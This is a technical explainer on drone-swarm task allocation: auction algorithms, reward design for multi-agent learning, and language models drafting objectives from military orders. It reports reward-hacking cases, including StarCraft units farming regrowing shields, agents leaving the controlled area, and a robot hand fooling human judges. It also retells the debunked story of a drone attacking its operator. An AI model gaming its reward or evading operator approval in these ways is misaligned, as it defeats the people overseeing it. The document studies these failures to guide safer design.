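An attrition penalty can have the same effect. Suppose two tasks worth 10 points each lie beyond the same defended ridge, and crossing it subtracts 8 points for expected losses. A drone bids 2 for the first task and 10 for the second, because the first bid already accounts for the crossing.

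Johnson and colleagues show that the auction can run forever with only two drones and two tasks. In a version of their example with distances added, drone 1 is at 0 km on a straight road, task 1 is at 10 km, task 2 is at 12 km and drone 2 is at 22 km.

| Round | Drone 1 | Drone 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bids 40 for task 1, then 48 for task 2 | Bids 40 for task 2, then 48 for task 1 |
| 2 | No bids | No bids |
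| 3 | Same as round 1 | Same as round 1 |

After the first round, drone 1 loses task 1 because its bid of 40 is below drone 2's 48. It must also release task 2, since it calculated its bid of 48 for that task as if it would already be at task 1. Drone 2 loses task 2 and releases task 1 for the same reason.

In the second round, drone 1 expects drone 2 to bid 48 for task 1 and 40 for task 2. Drone 1 can open with only 40 or 38, so it doesn't bid, and neither does drone 2. Once both have reported empty bundles, the auction is back in its starting state.

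This two-step pattern depends on what each drone expects of the other, but Johnson and colleagues note that different assumptions can produce longer cycles. A cycle can involve any number of drones and tasks, and breaking one cycle doesn't prevent another. They also say there is no simple way to detect cycles during the auction.

An engineer can look for the cause in simulation by recording the true gains in each bundle. If any gain is higher than the one before it, the score breaks the condition. Finding no such increase in a test doesn't prove the score is safe, because other layouts may still produce one.

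### Three repairs

The simplest repair is to measure every distance from the drone's starting point. The second is to prevent a drone's bid for a task from rising between rounds. In the third, bid warping, the drone still uses the true score to choose tasks but announces a changed bid. The table shows the result of each repair in the road example, with totals calculated from the distance actually flown.

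| Repair | Drone 1's bids for tasks 1 and 2 | Allocation | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the starting point | 40 and 38 | One task each | 80 |
| Bids that never rise | 40 and 48, then 0 and 0 | No tasks | 0 |
| Bid warping | 40 and 40 | Drone 1 does both | 88 |

Scoring tasks by their distance from the starting point meets the condition because taking one task doesn't change the bid for another. But this score ignores the advantage of doing neighbouring tasks together, and this can override the commander's priorities.

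**Example – A task near the launch point displaces a more important one**

Drone 1 has time for two tasks. The two tasks on the road are worth 50 each, and a third task, 5 km behind the drone, is worth 44. The drone calculates each bid from its starting point, so it bids 40 for task 1, 39 for the third task and 38 for task 2. It chooses task 1 and the third task, flies 20 km and scores 74, whereas tasks 1 and 2 would have scored 88.

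The engineer could raise task 2's weight to get it into the plan, but that would misstate its importance and could cause the opposite mistake on another map.

**Bids that never rise.** Choi and colleagues suggested this repair in their original work on CBBA. If c(t) is the gain in round t, the drone bids

c̃(t) = min{c(t), c̃(t − 1)}.

In the road example, neither drone can bid in the second round, so both drones' bids fall to 0. Because those bids can never rise again, the drones agree to do nothing. Raising both weights from 50 to 5,000 would produce the same result, because the bids would still fall to 0. A temporary conflict can therefore exclude a top-priority task for the rest of the auction.

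**Bid warping.** The drone ranks tasks by their true gains but never announces more for a task than for the one it added before:

announced bid = min{true gain, previous announced bid}.

Drone 1 still adds task 2 because the true gain from it is 48, but it announces 40. Drone 2 also announces 40 for each task, and drone 1 wins both ties. The best allocation here gives both tasks to one drone, for a total of 88.

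The announced bids look to other drones as if they came from a score that meets the condition. No drone can later beat the team's highest bid by adding other tasks first, so that bid becomes final once every drone has received it. The same reasoning then applies to the next highest bid. *Decentralized Task Allocation Using Local Information Consistency Assumptions* (Johnson, Choi and colleagues, 2017) proves that the number of rounds is at most twice the number of tasks times the network diameter. For four drones in a chain with six tasks, the limit is 36 rounds.

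The proof requires a drone to calculate the same gain whenever it faces the same bundle. If the software estimates scores from random simulations, for example to allow for wind, it has to reuse the same random samples throughout the auction. Sampling alone can also break the condition, because in a small sample the route through task 1 may appear to reach task 2 sooner than the direct route, even though it takes longer on average.

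A drawback of bid warping is that a drone can lose a task it has a strong reason to keep, because its announced bid understates its gain. If a third drone bids 41 for task 2, it wins the task from drone 1, which announced 40 but would have gained 48.

### Results in simulation

In the 2012 simulations, each task added 50 to the score, and a fuel penalty was subtracted for the distance flown. With six drones and 5 to 50 tasks, bid warping scored much higher than CBBA using distances from the starting point, and about as high as a central planner that assigned one task at a time. Bid warping's scores also varied less between runs. In another test, with 60 tasks and uncertain flight and task times, it again matched the central planner. Both methods choose greedily, so matching scores don't show that either found the best allocation.

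The 2017 tests were larger, with 500 trials for each setting and a separate computer for each drone. Each task was worth 100 and expired after 100 time units. Bid warping scored the same as two methods that require the whole team to agree on some information before continuing. With 20 drones and 200 tasks, one of these, a sequential auction, needed nearly 2,000 rounds. The other assigned several tasks at once and was much faster, but still took about 50 more rounds than bid warping.

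CBBA with distances from the starting point finished slightly sooner than bid warping but scored lower, even with 20 drones. Johnson and colleagues also removed the task deadlines and compared the scores with a theoretical upper limit on the total. Bid warping performed well against this limit, which is stronger evidence than matching another greedy method.

Every task had the same reward in both papers' distance tests, so the results show how well bid warping groups nearby tasks, but not how well it protects important ones. An engineer should repeat the test with the commander's weights and record both the total score and how often the team completes the first priority.

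Turner and colleagues tested a different way to reach agreement. Every drone bids the same constant for every task, and the drone with the higher fixed rank wins any conflict. Constant bids meet the condition whatever score a drone uses to choose its tasks. In 50 simulated rescues per setting, 14 drones delivered food or medicine to between 84 and 266 locations. When the drones formed a chain in rank order, they agreed after about 7 rounds on average, compared with 13.5 to 17.5 for bid warping.

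The constant bids also led to more completed tasks. Drones that chose by the same score as the bid-warping team completed up to 8.2 more on average, and drones that chose the earliest deadline first completed up to 17.4 more. But choosing by deadline made drones fly three to four times as far per task. Choosing by deadline did best when the team had time for most tasks, and choosing by score did best when there were too many.

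These tests also valued all tasks equally. With constant bids, a commander's weights can still influence which tasks a drone chooses, but they can't determine which drone gets a contested task. A high-ranking drone may take the radar site even if a lower-ranking drone is closer or has a better sensor.

Engineers still use bid warping. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) applies it to satellites because the method for scoring their observations doesn't always meet the condition. *PBW-CBBA* adds a step that restores a bid when the bundle that changed it no longer applies, and reports stable agreement and efficient allocations in simulation.

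Other recent comparisons focus on poor radio links. *Comparison of Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms Considering Non-Ideal Communication Factors* (Cao, Long and colleagues, 2025) tests CBBA and five other methods with lost packets, bit errors and delays. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* covers the version of CBBA that doesn't require drones to act in step. These tests can help an engineer choose a method for a jammed area, but they don't compare the three repairs.

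The 2017 version of bid warping saves bandwidth by sending only changes, so a lost message can leave part of the team with an old bid. Johnson and colleagues recommend the original CBBA exchange for unreliable links because it resends every bid in each round.

### Tasks that are worth more together

A drone travels less when it does neighbouring tasks together. A commander may also value a set of results more than the sum of their separate values, and bid warping can then discard most of that extra value.

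**Example – Photographs of both ends of a bridge**

Engineers need pictures of both ends of a bridge from the same camera. A picture of one end alone is worth 10, and the pair is worth 100. Drone 1 can photograph both ends, gaining 10 from the first picture and 90 from the second, but it bids 10 for each. Drone 2 can reach only the far end, where its better camera makes the picture worth 12.

Drone 2 wins the far end, and drone 1 keeps the near end, for a total of 22. With unwarped bids of 10 and 90, drone 1 would have kept both ends and scored 100.

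Johnson and colleagues give a guarantee for such cases:

best possible total ≤ (2 + ε) × total from bid warping.

The number ε measures how much a gain can rise. In the bridge example, drone 1's gain from the far end can rise from 10 to 90, a factor of 9, so ε is 8 and the guarantee is a tenth of the best total. If gains never rise, ε is 0 and the guarantee returns to one-half.

This guarantee also requires that adding a task never lowers the total. A distance penalty can violate that requirement, because the penalty for a remote task may exceed its reward. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that no useful value of ε exists for the distance score in their simulations.

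Warping changes bids proportionally less when task weights are large compared with travel costs. If the two road tasks had weights of 5,000 each instead of 50, the gains would be 4,990 and 4,998, so warping would change the second bid by less than 0.2%. Warping is still needed, because even a small increase in gain can start a cycle.

None of the three repairs helps when no drone can make a positive first bid. Suppose three tasks worth 50 each lie together, 60 km away. Any one of them alone would score −10, so no drone bids. One flight to all three would score 90, but an auction that adds one task at a time never scores that combination.

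It is better to auction the tasks in such a cluster as a group. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* proposes bids on groups of nearby tasks, and notes that most extensions of CBBA still bid on one task at a time. The engineer can also group tasks before the auction starts. Listing the bridge photographs as one task worth 100 lets drone 1 announce their full value, but if no drone has time for both ends, the team photographs neither.

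Grouping doesn't work if different drones have to do the connected tasks. Suppose the commander says watching the crossings is worth much more once the force knows what the radar covers. If one drone examines the radar site while another watches the crossings, the value of the second drone's work depends on the first drone's bundle. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* explains that such links between robots remove the performance guarantee and can prevent agreement. Bid warping can't restore either, because its proof assumes each drone's gains depend only on its own bundle.

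The engineer can avoid this dependency by holding two auctions. The first assigns only the radar site. The second assigns the crossings and villages, using the higher score for the crossings if a drone has won the radar site and the lower score otherwise. The scores stay fixed during each auction, so they meet the condition.

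## Designing rewards for swarms that learn their own behaviour

An auction requires an engineer to write the formula behind every bid, but drones can also learn to divide up work by practising in a simulator. They do this through reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers call it multi-agent reinforcement learning when several vehicles learn together.

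An optimiser searches for the best plan for one mission. Training instead produces a policy, which is a rule that links what a drone observes to what it does next. The software has to

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ],

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and E means the average over many simulated missions. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, reduces the value of later rewards.

Koifman, Iceland and colleagues (2026, *Sensor to Pixels*) trained simulated robots for 300 million steps to gather in one place, using 10 robots for half of the steps and 20 for the other half. The training software used every robot's position to calculate rewards, but a trained robot acts only on the directions of the neighbours it can sense.

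The software learns the commander's aim only from the reward and any rules built into the simulator. Changing that aim also takes longer than with an optimiser. The staff can change a task's weight and rerun an optimiser, but a trained policy has no task weights to edit, so the engineer usually has to retrain it.

### The mission measure and the training reward

The mission measure is what the commander wants, such as the share of missions in which the team examines the radar site. The software maximises a training reward, which often differs from that measure. A drone that starts with random actions will almost never finish a 60-minute task, so rewarding only completion would give it almost nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards for steps along the way, and the drones may learn to collect those without finishing the task.

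*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) is a benchmark based on a video game, in which each unit in a small army learns separately. The team receives a reward equal to the damage it does, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, all scaled so that the total is at most about 20. The benchmark compares methods by the share of battles they win.

Even a technical setting such as the discount factor can make the reward differ from the mission measure. It makes the value of every task decay exponentially with delay, whether or not the commander considers the task urgent.

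**Example – A training setting removes the radar site**

Two drones train on the river scenario with scores of 100, 30 and 10. Each step lasts a minute, and the drones receive a task's score when they finish it. The engineer uses a discount factor of 0.95, as Koifman and colleagues did. Finishing the radar site at minute 60 is then worth only 4.6. The best plan that includes the site scores 12.4, but sending each drone to a crossing and then a village scores 14.4, so the best policy skips the site.

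With a discount factor of 0.99, the site is worth 55 and the best policy includes it.

### Paying for detections

Suppose two drones search for three targets and receive 1 point per detection. They earn 10 points if they repeatedly lose and find one target until they have detected it ten times, but only 3 if they find all three targets once. If only the first detection of each target earns a point, the repeated detections earn 1 point and the full search earns 3. The simulator tracks each target's identity, so the reward can use it even if the drones can't distinguish the targets in flight.

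In 2016, a single learner playing a boat-racing game made this mistake famous. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, describes how the software circled a lagoon to hit three targets that kept reappearing. It never finished the race, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

*Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) rewards its reconnaissance drones for each map cell that no drone has seen before and subtracts a constant at every step to discourage stalling. Separate weighted terms penalise redundant coverage and drones that fly too close together.

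A one-time reward for finding a target gives a drone no reason to stay with it. If the commander wants the targets kept under watch, the team can instead earn points for each minute that at least one drone watches each target. If the team loses a target, it stops earning those points until a drone finds the target again, and it gets no bonus for finding it.

### Shaping rewards

A shaping reward is an extra reward that guides the learner towards behaviour it would rarely find by chance. An engineer might give a drone 1 point for each kilometre it flies towards the radar site. But a drone that flies from 5 km away to 2 km away and back would get 3 points per loop. After 34 loops it would have 102 points, more than the 100 for examining the site. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, software learning to ride a bicycle to a goal went round in loops for the same reason.

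Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such faults to the form of the extra reward. Their remedy starts with a potential Φ(s), a number for each situation s. When a drone moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let the potential be minus the distance to the radar site in kilometres, with no discounting, so γ is 1. Flying in from 5 km to 2 km earns −2 − (−5) = 3, and flying back out earns −5 − (−2) = −3. The loop earns 0. On a longer route, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is

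Σₜ F(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation).

This is 0 for any route that ends where it began.

With discounting, the loop's total can differ from 0. If γ is 0.9 and each leg takes one step, the loop earns 0.95. But a drone that hovers 5 km from the site for two steps also earns 0.95, so the loop still has no advantage.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based reward never changes which policies are optimal. An engineer who adds any other kind of reward needs to know more about the problem to be sure that the optimal policies stay the same.

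The engineer also has to check how the end of the mission affects rewards. If the drones stop wherever their batteries run out, a drone 1 km from the site earns 4 points more than one 5 km away. Setting the potential to 0 at the end of every mission removes this difference.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) describe the 1999 guarantee as applying to a single agent. If a team shares one reward and one potential, the total shaping reward is the same for every combination of policies, so the best combination remains the best. But the drones may not find it, because each one learns while the others are still changing their behaviour.

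### Who gets the credit

The simplest way to reward a team is to give every drone the team score. The engineer can instead reward each drone for its own work. The table shows the reward drone 2 would receive in the river scenario while drone 1 examines the radar site.

| Drone 2's work | Team reward | Individual reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also examines the radar site | 100 | 100 | 0 |
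| Watches both crossings | 160 | 60 | 60 |
| Checks all three villages | 130 | 30 | 30 |

Under the individual reward, drone 2 earns most by repeating drone 1's work, so the team scores 100 when it could have scored 160. The team reward correctly favours the crossings, but it also depends on what drone 1 does. Suppose drone 2 watches the crossings in a mission where drone 1 tries the villages, and the team scores 90. In the next mission, drone 2 checks the villages while drone 1 examines the site, and the team scores 130. Drone 2 has received more for the villages, although the crossings added more to the team's score than the villages would have in the first mission, and would have added more in the second. With 20 drones trying different actions, a drone may need a great many missions to learn which of its own actions helped.

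The difference reward removes most of this noise:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ).

G is the team score, z is what all the drones did, and z₋ᵢ is the same mission without drone i. A drone over a site that another drone is already examining earns 100 − 100 = 0. In the two missions above, drone 2 would earn 60 for the crossings and 30 for the villages.

Wolpert and Tumer studied this kind of reward about 25 years ago in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*. Since G(z₋ᵢ) doesn't depend on what drone i does, any action change that raises its difference reward raises the team score by the same amount. In their earlier tests on a crowding problem, the method gave results up to orders of magnitude better than the team reward. They also found that replacing an agent's action with its average action in the calculation usually worked better than removing the agent. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in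 *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, say a good individual reward must be "aligned" with the team's aim and "learnable".

The difference reward works poorly when drones duplicate each other's work. If two drones examine the radar site, both earn 0, because removing either one leaves the site examined. Both may then learn to leave. The reward also gives little guidance on tasks that need several drones at once, since a drone that arrives alone earns 0 and has no reason to return. D++ addresses this second problem by adding imagined copies of the drone to the calculation.

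Calculating a difference reward requires rerunning the simulation once for each drone, with that drone removed. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tested whether the extra runs are worthwhile. Eight simulated agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fought a fire on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The simulator replayed each step without one agent's work but with the same random spread of fire, so chance didn't affect the comparison.

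The learning algorithm stayed the same and only the reward changed. The burn score, which measures how long the map's cells burned, was 26.6% with the team reward and 20.9% with the difference reward. The difference reward did better in all eight pairs of training runs, and in all eight it also beat a local reward for treating cells on or next to the fire. That local reward gave two agents full credit each for treating the same cell, much like the individual reward in the table.

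A neural network can estimate each agent's credit without the extra simulation, but in Moghaddasi's test, using these estimates did no better than using the team reward. Four such networks predicted the team's results well, with an R² of about 0.9, but overestimated the credit for single actions by a factor of 9 to 42. Accurate prediction of the team score is therefore poor evidence that the credit is right.

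### Drone studies that vary the reward

Recent drone studies differ on whether to reward the team or the individual. In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), both kinds of reward led to high mission success, and individual rewards were somewhat more stable. *Toward Secure Communications for a UAV Swarm with Movable Antennas in SAGIN* (2026) mixes the two, and performance fell noticeably when drones received only individual rewards. The results may differ because individual rewards work well when drones rarely compete for the same work, but neither study establishes this.

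The weights can matter more than this choice. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) describes training drones to fly together past obstacles without radio. The table shows the share of successful flights as obstacle density increased.

| Weights on the reward terms | Fewest obstacles | Middle setting | Most obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 100% | 99% | 97% |
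| All equal | 82% | 74% | 54% |

In any weighted sum, the effect of equal weights depends on the units and range of each term, so equal weights aren't neutral. The tuned weights produced safer flights, but the comparison doesn't test whether those weights match a commander's priorities.

A penalty can also be so large that a swarm does nothing. Koifman and colleagues deducted 0.5 from the reward whenever a robot lost sight of a neighbour, and the robots gathered successfully. With no penalty they gathered quickly but less reliably, and with a penalty of 1 they all stood still.

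The other rewards help explain this. Each step spent standing still carried a penalty of 0.01, which adds up to at most 0.2 after discounting, however long the robot waits. If the swarm's radius shrank by 0.5 at every step, the reward for gathering would add up to 1, and a penalty of 1 for losing one neighbour early on would cancel it.

Learners may also favour whichever reward is easiest to earn. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), which isn't about drones, found that a policy trained on two symmetrically combined rewards collapsed onto the easier one. In the river scenario, drones could learn to check villages long before they first finish the radar site. An engineer should therefore track success on each kind of task throughout training.

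Some systems change the weights during training. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Atatcks* (2025) gradually shifts the emphasis from safety to performance, so a commander's approval of the starting weights does not cover the later ones.

Removing one reward term at a time shows which terms affect the mission. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Exploration in Wildfire Response* (2026) did this with ten terms and measured how many fires and map tiles the drones saw. In one scenario, drones found an average of 0.6 fires without the discovery term and about one when any other term was removed. Drones in the version labelled "exploration", apparently trained without that term, viewed 150 tiles, 60 more than those in the full version. This suggests that a term's name may not reliably indicate its effect.

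### Teams that exploited their rewards

The best-documented cases of teams exploiting a reward come from games and predate 2025. Some StarCraft units have shields that regrow after damage. Mikayel Samvelyan, a designer of the StarCraft benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that teams learned to leave such enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. The reward is 1 point for each point of damage and 200 for a win, so doing 200 points of damage to regrown shields adds as much reward as winning. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same behaviour in a battle of three units against five, where the reward rose quickly while the share of battles won fell.

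In another early StarCraft experiment, the researchers used no shaping rewards, and the team's reward rose. When they watched the battles, they found that the units had left the area the learning software controlled, and the game's built-in program had then taken over and fought for them. A separate count of wins would not have exposed this, because the team was winning. The designers fixed the problem by changing how the simulator handled the boundary.

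Dharna and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment in which two teams learned to play hide-and-seek. The hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely, so the researchers enclosed the playing area. Later, the seekers learned to ride on top of a box to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through the outer wall so that the seekers couldn't use them.

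### The 2023 story of a drone attacking its operator

A much-repeated example of a drone exploiting its reward never happened. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traces the story to a talk at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites but needed a human's approval for each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator for refusing approval. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton added that after the drone was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower instead.

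On 2 June 2023, the Society published a correction in which Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment, though he considered the outcome plausible. Verdict reports that Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also said the Air Force "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved.

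As a thought experiment, the story of the drone that attacks its operator illustrates a badly designed reward. The drone earns points for destroying a site whether or not the operator approved the strike, so a penalty for killing the operator only shifts the incentive to other ways around a refusal, such as destroying the communication tower. Rewarding only approved strikes would remove the incentive to stop the operator from refusing. A rule outside the learned policy that blocks the weapon without approval would be safer still. The story could happen in a simulation only if someone had also made the operator and the tower possible targets.

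### Comparing the remedies

Limits belong in constraints, as they do with an optimiser. Moghaddasi's simulator rejects any water drop within one cell of a ground crew, whatever reward the drop would have earned. Drones also need software that enforces such rules in flight by blocking the policy's actions. Blocking actions works when a single act is forbidden, but a limit on a rate, such as losing no more than one drone in 20 missions, needs a different method because no single action breaks it. The engineer can measure the loss rate over many simulated missions and raise the penalty for losing a drone until the policy meets the limit.

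A separate mission measure would have caught the shield exploit, because the share of wins fell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises recording real task measures separately from the training reward. In one of its examples, a drone earns a coverage reward by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously low. The mission measure can also help engineers choose a policy. Koifman and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 3 million steps and tested each copy on a fixed set of 40 layouts. The copies they chose came from steps 81 million and 42 million, well before training ended. The final test needs different missions from those used to choose the policy.

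A low mission measure may mean that the reward is wrong or that training is unfinished. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes both cases in a learner that can end its task by falling into a pit. When falling in gave a reward of 20, it was the best policy. When the reward was 5, falling in was a mistake, but a poorly trained learner did it anyway, and the researchers at first blamed the reward. To tell the cases apart, an engineer can write a good plan by hand and calculate its training reward. If the unwanted behaviour earns more than this plan, the reward is at fault. If it earns less, the software has not yet found the best policy.

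Adversarial scenarios are missions that a person or another program designs to make the policy fail. They can reveal faults that don't appear in ordinary missions, just as the hide-and-seek teams exposed faults in their simulator. But a program that designs scenarios can also exploit its own reward. In PAIRED, a method from 2020, such a program received a higher reward when one learner did much better than another. In a robot-control test, it appeared to tell the two learners apart, and made the task easier for one while pushing harder against the other. Engineers can discard scenarios that even a hand-written plan can't solve.

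A reward can be learned from people's preferences instead of written as a formula. A person watches two clips of the software's behaviour and picks the better one, and the software learns a reward that fits those choices. The person judges the new policy's behaviour directly, whereas weights inferred from a planner's past choices rely on old missions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) still treats these learned rewards as approximations, because people's feedback may be noisy or inconsistent.

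The person comparing behaviours may also see too little to judge them correctly. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues to help people judge depth. A commander comparing drone missions on a map has a similar problem if the map shows where the drones flew but not where their cameras pointed.

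For most drone teams, designers should start with constraints and a separate measure of mission success, because the commander can check both without understanding the reward. Someone should also watch a sample of the missions, which is how researchers discovered that the StarCraft units were leaving the battlefield.

### From simulation to the field

An exploit in simulation is good evidence of a fault in the reward or the simulator, but finding none is weaker evidence that a swarm will behave well in the field. If a policy completes 1,000 simulated missions without a failure, its failure rate on similar missions is probably below 0.3%, but a real crossing may have wind, jamming or decoys that the simulator left out.

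A policy can also depend on the simulator's errors. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained software to play the video game *Doom* inside a neural network's simulation of the game. The software learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, which would not have worked in the real game.

Real flights are expensive, but even a few can reveal a large gap between simulated and real performance. Suppose a policy examines the radar site in 97% of simulated missions but in only six of ten real flights. If the simulated rate were correct, a result that bad would occur less than once in 5,000 sets of ten flights, so the simulator almost certainly omits or misrepresents something important. Ten successes out of ten would be less conclusive, because a policy that fails on a quarter of its flights still has about a 6% chance of that result.

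## Using a language model to draft the objective

So far an engineer has written every objective function and reward by hand. A language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft one from the commander's own words. The U.S. Defense Department is running a contest for such software. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan asks for plain-language commands that express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". A solver needs the effects as tasks, the constraints as limits and the timing as time windows. Priorities are harder to translate because the solver needs a ranking or a set of numbers, which the commander's words may not include.

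### From an order to a solver

Suppose the commander of the river force says: "The radar comes first. Then watch both crossings, and check the villages if you can. No drone flies longer than 60 minutes." Six steps turn this into an allocation:

1. Extract the tasks and conditions. The order contains six tasks and one limit, and each task has to match an entry on the staff's map.
2. Separate constraints from preferences. The 60 minutes is a constraint, while "if you can" marks a preference.
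3. Choose a form, such as a weighted sum or a ranked objective.
4. Propose weights, if the form needs them.
5. Write the problem as code or as a formal specification.
6. Run a solver on it.

The language model can do the first five steps, and an ordinary solver does the last.

Formal specifications often use temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and in what order, and small mistakes in it matter. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes a sample order from the contest guidance, which tells a craft to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Let h mean that the craft holds position and t that a threat has crossed the line. Writing the order as h U t, "h until t", would be an easy mistake. U requires t to happen eventually, so the craft would violate the formula if no threat ever crossed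 the line. The weaker operator W, in h W t, lets the craft hold position indefinitely.

The staff can instead ask the language model for the allocation itself, without a formula. But then they can't look up the value assumed for a village, and no solver has shown that the plan is the best available. When a drone fails, the model has to produce a new plan, perhaps on different assumptions, whereas a solver can rerun the same formula with one fewer drone. The staff can still treat the model's plan as a suggestion and score it with an objective function they already trust.

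Two early systems show both approaches. COA-GPT, which U.S. Army researchers presented in 2024, produced courses of action directly from a mission description and revised them in response to a commander's comments. Eureka (2023) drafted training rewards for simulated robots and rewrote them based on the training results. Its developers already had a separate measure of success for each task, which a mission order rarely supplies. Much of the later research is about whether a draft is faithful to the text it came from.

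### Three readings of "the radar comes first"

The commander's first sentence could refer to time, rank or weight. The table shows what each reading produces with two drones available and the staff's original task scores of 5, 3 and 2.

| Reading | What the draft contains | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest in time | No other task may start until a drone has finished at the radar site | One drone examines the site. The other waits until minute 60, then does the crossings or the villages |
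| Strict ranking | Secure the site, then the crossings, then the villages | The site and both crossings, finished at minute 60 |
| Larger weight | 5 for the site, 3 for each crossing, 2 for each village | Both crossings and all three villages, but not the site |

If the commander needs all results by minute 60, the first reading leaves time only for the radar site.

"Check the villages if you can" doesn't specify how much a village is worth relative to anything else. Suppose the language model keeps the scores of 5 and 3 and must choose a score for each village. If it chooses 1, the best plan covers the site and both crossings, but if it chooses 2, the best plan drops the site, as it did with the staff's scores. Nothing in the order favors 1 over 2, yet the choice determines whether a drone goes to the commander's first priority.

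A draft might also take "if you can" literally and require the team to check all three villages, since one drone can do so in 60 minutes. Combined with a strict ranking for the radar site, that requirement leaves both crossings unwatched.

One more sentence from the commander would help more than a better guess at the scores. For example, "If only one drone flies, send it to the radar" would rule out the scores of 5, 3 and 2, as the same choice in a planner's record does.

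### Drafts that run without error

*SemOPT* (2026), a paper on repairing such drafts, distinguishes syntactic errors from semantic ones. A syntactic error means that the code doesn't run or the solver finds the problem infeasible. When the error is semantic, the code runs and returns a total, but the mathematics doesn't match the intent of the text.

A solver can't detect a wrong tradeoff because it has nothing to compare the weights with. Any positive scores for the site, crossings and villages make a valid problem with an optimal answer. The table shows the different ways four errors would appear in the river scenario.

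| Error in the draft | Result |
|---|---|
| A missing semicolon | The program stops with an error message |
| No limit on flying time | The solver can give all six tasks to one drone and report a total of 17 |
| The wrong crossing on the map | The solver returns a normal plan that sends a drone to the wrong place |
| A village score of 2 where the commander would accept 1 | The solver returns a normal plan without the radar site |

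A common way to repair drafts is to feed the solver's error messages back to the language model. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), this addresses only the 21–31% of failures that are pure coding errors. The survey also describes models that, when asked to check their own work, switch back and forth between correct and incorrect formulations or revise code that was already correct.

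### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark can test whether a drafted objective runs, whether it matches an expert's reference formulation, or whether it ranks plans as the commander would. Most published scores measure the first two.

The survey reports that language models draft optimisation models with near-perfect accuracy on simple benchmarks but do much worse on harder problems. It cites ReLoop, a 2026 study that tested language models on problems combining several requirements. The solver found a feasible solution for 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's drafts, but only 0.5% of the formulations were correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus got 22.6% correct, or 31.1% with ReLoop's extra checks. Both developers have since released newer models, so these figures may not reflect current error rates, but they show that a draft can yield a feasible solution and still be wrong.

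*NLData2Opt* (2026), a benchmark that supplies data along with the text, also found that drafts compiled more often than they reached the reference total. Another of its measures counts a model as correct if it optimises in the right direction (maximising or minimising) and uses the right relation (≤, ≥ or =) in each constraint, whatever the numbers are. This is a reasonable test of structure, but a model would pass with scores of 5, 3 and 2 or with scores of 100, 30 and 10.

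Comparing totals can also mislead. With all three drones in the river scenario, scores of 8, 3 and 1 give a total of 17, the same as the staff's 5, 3 and 2. With only two drones, the plan based on the first set includes the radar site, while the plan based on the staff's set drops it. Doubling every score changes the total but never the plan, so a harmless draft can fail the comparison. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) instead grades the variables, constraints and objective separately. It tested GPT-5, LLaMA and DeepSeek this way on four problems with six prompting methods. For a commander's order, the objective's grade is the one to read first.

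A program that translates instructions into temporal logic must get the formula's structure right and link each phrase to the correct object in the system, a step called grounding. *GinSign* (2025) measures structure and grounding separately. The table compares GinSign with Lang2LTL, an earlier translator.

| Test set | Lang2LTL, structure | Lang2LTL, structure and grounding | GinSign, structure | GinSign, structure and grounding |
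|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Search and rescue | 100% | 59.0% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Warehouse | 100% | 38.8% | 100% | 95.0% |

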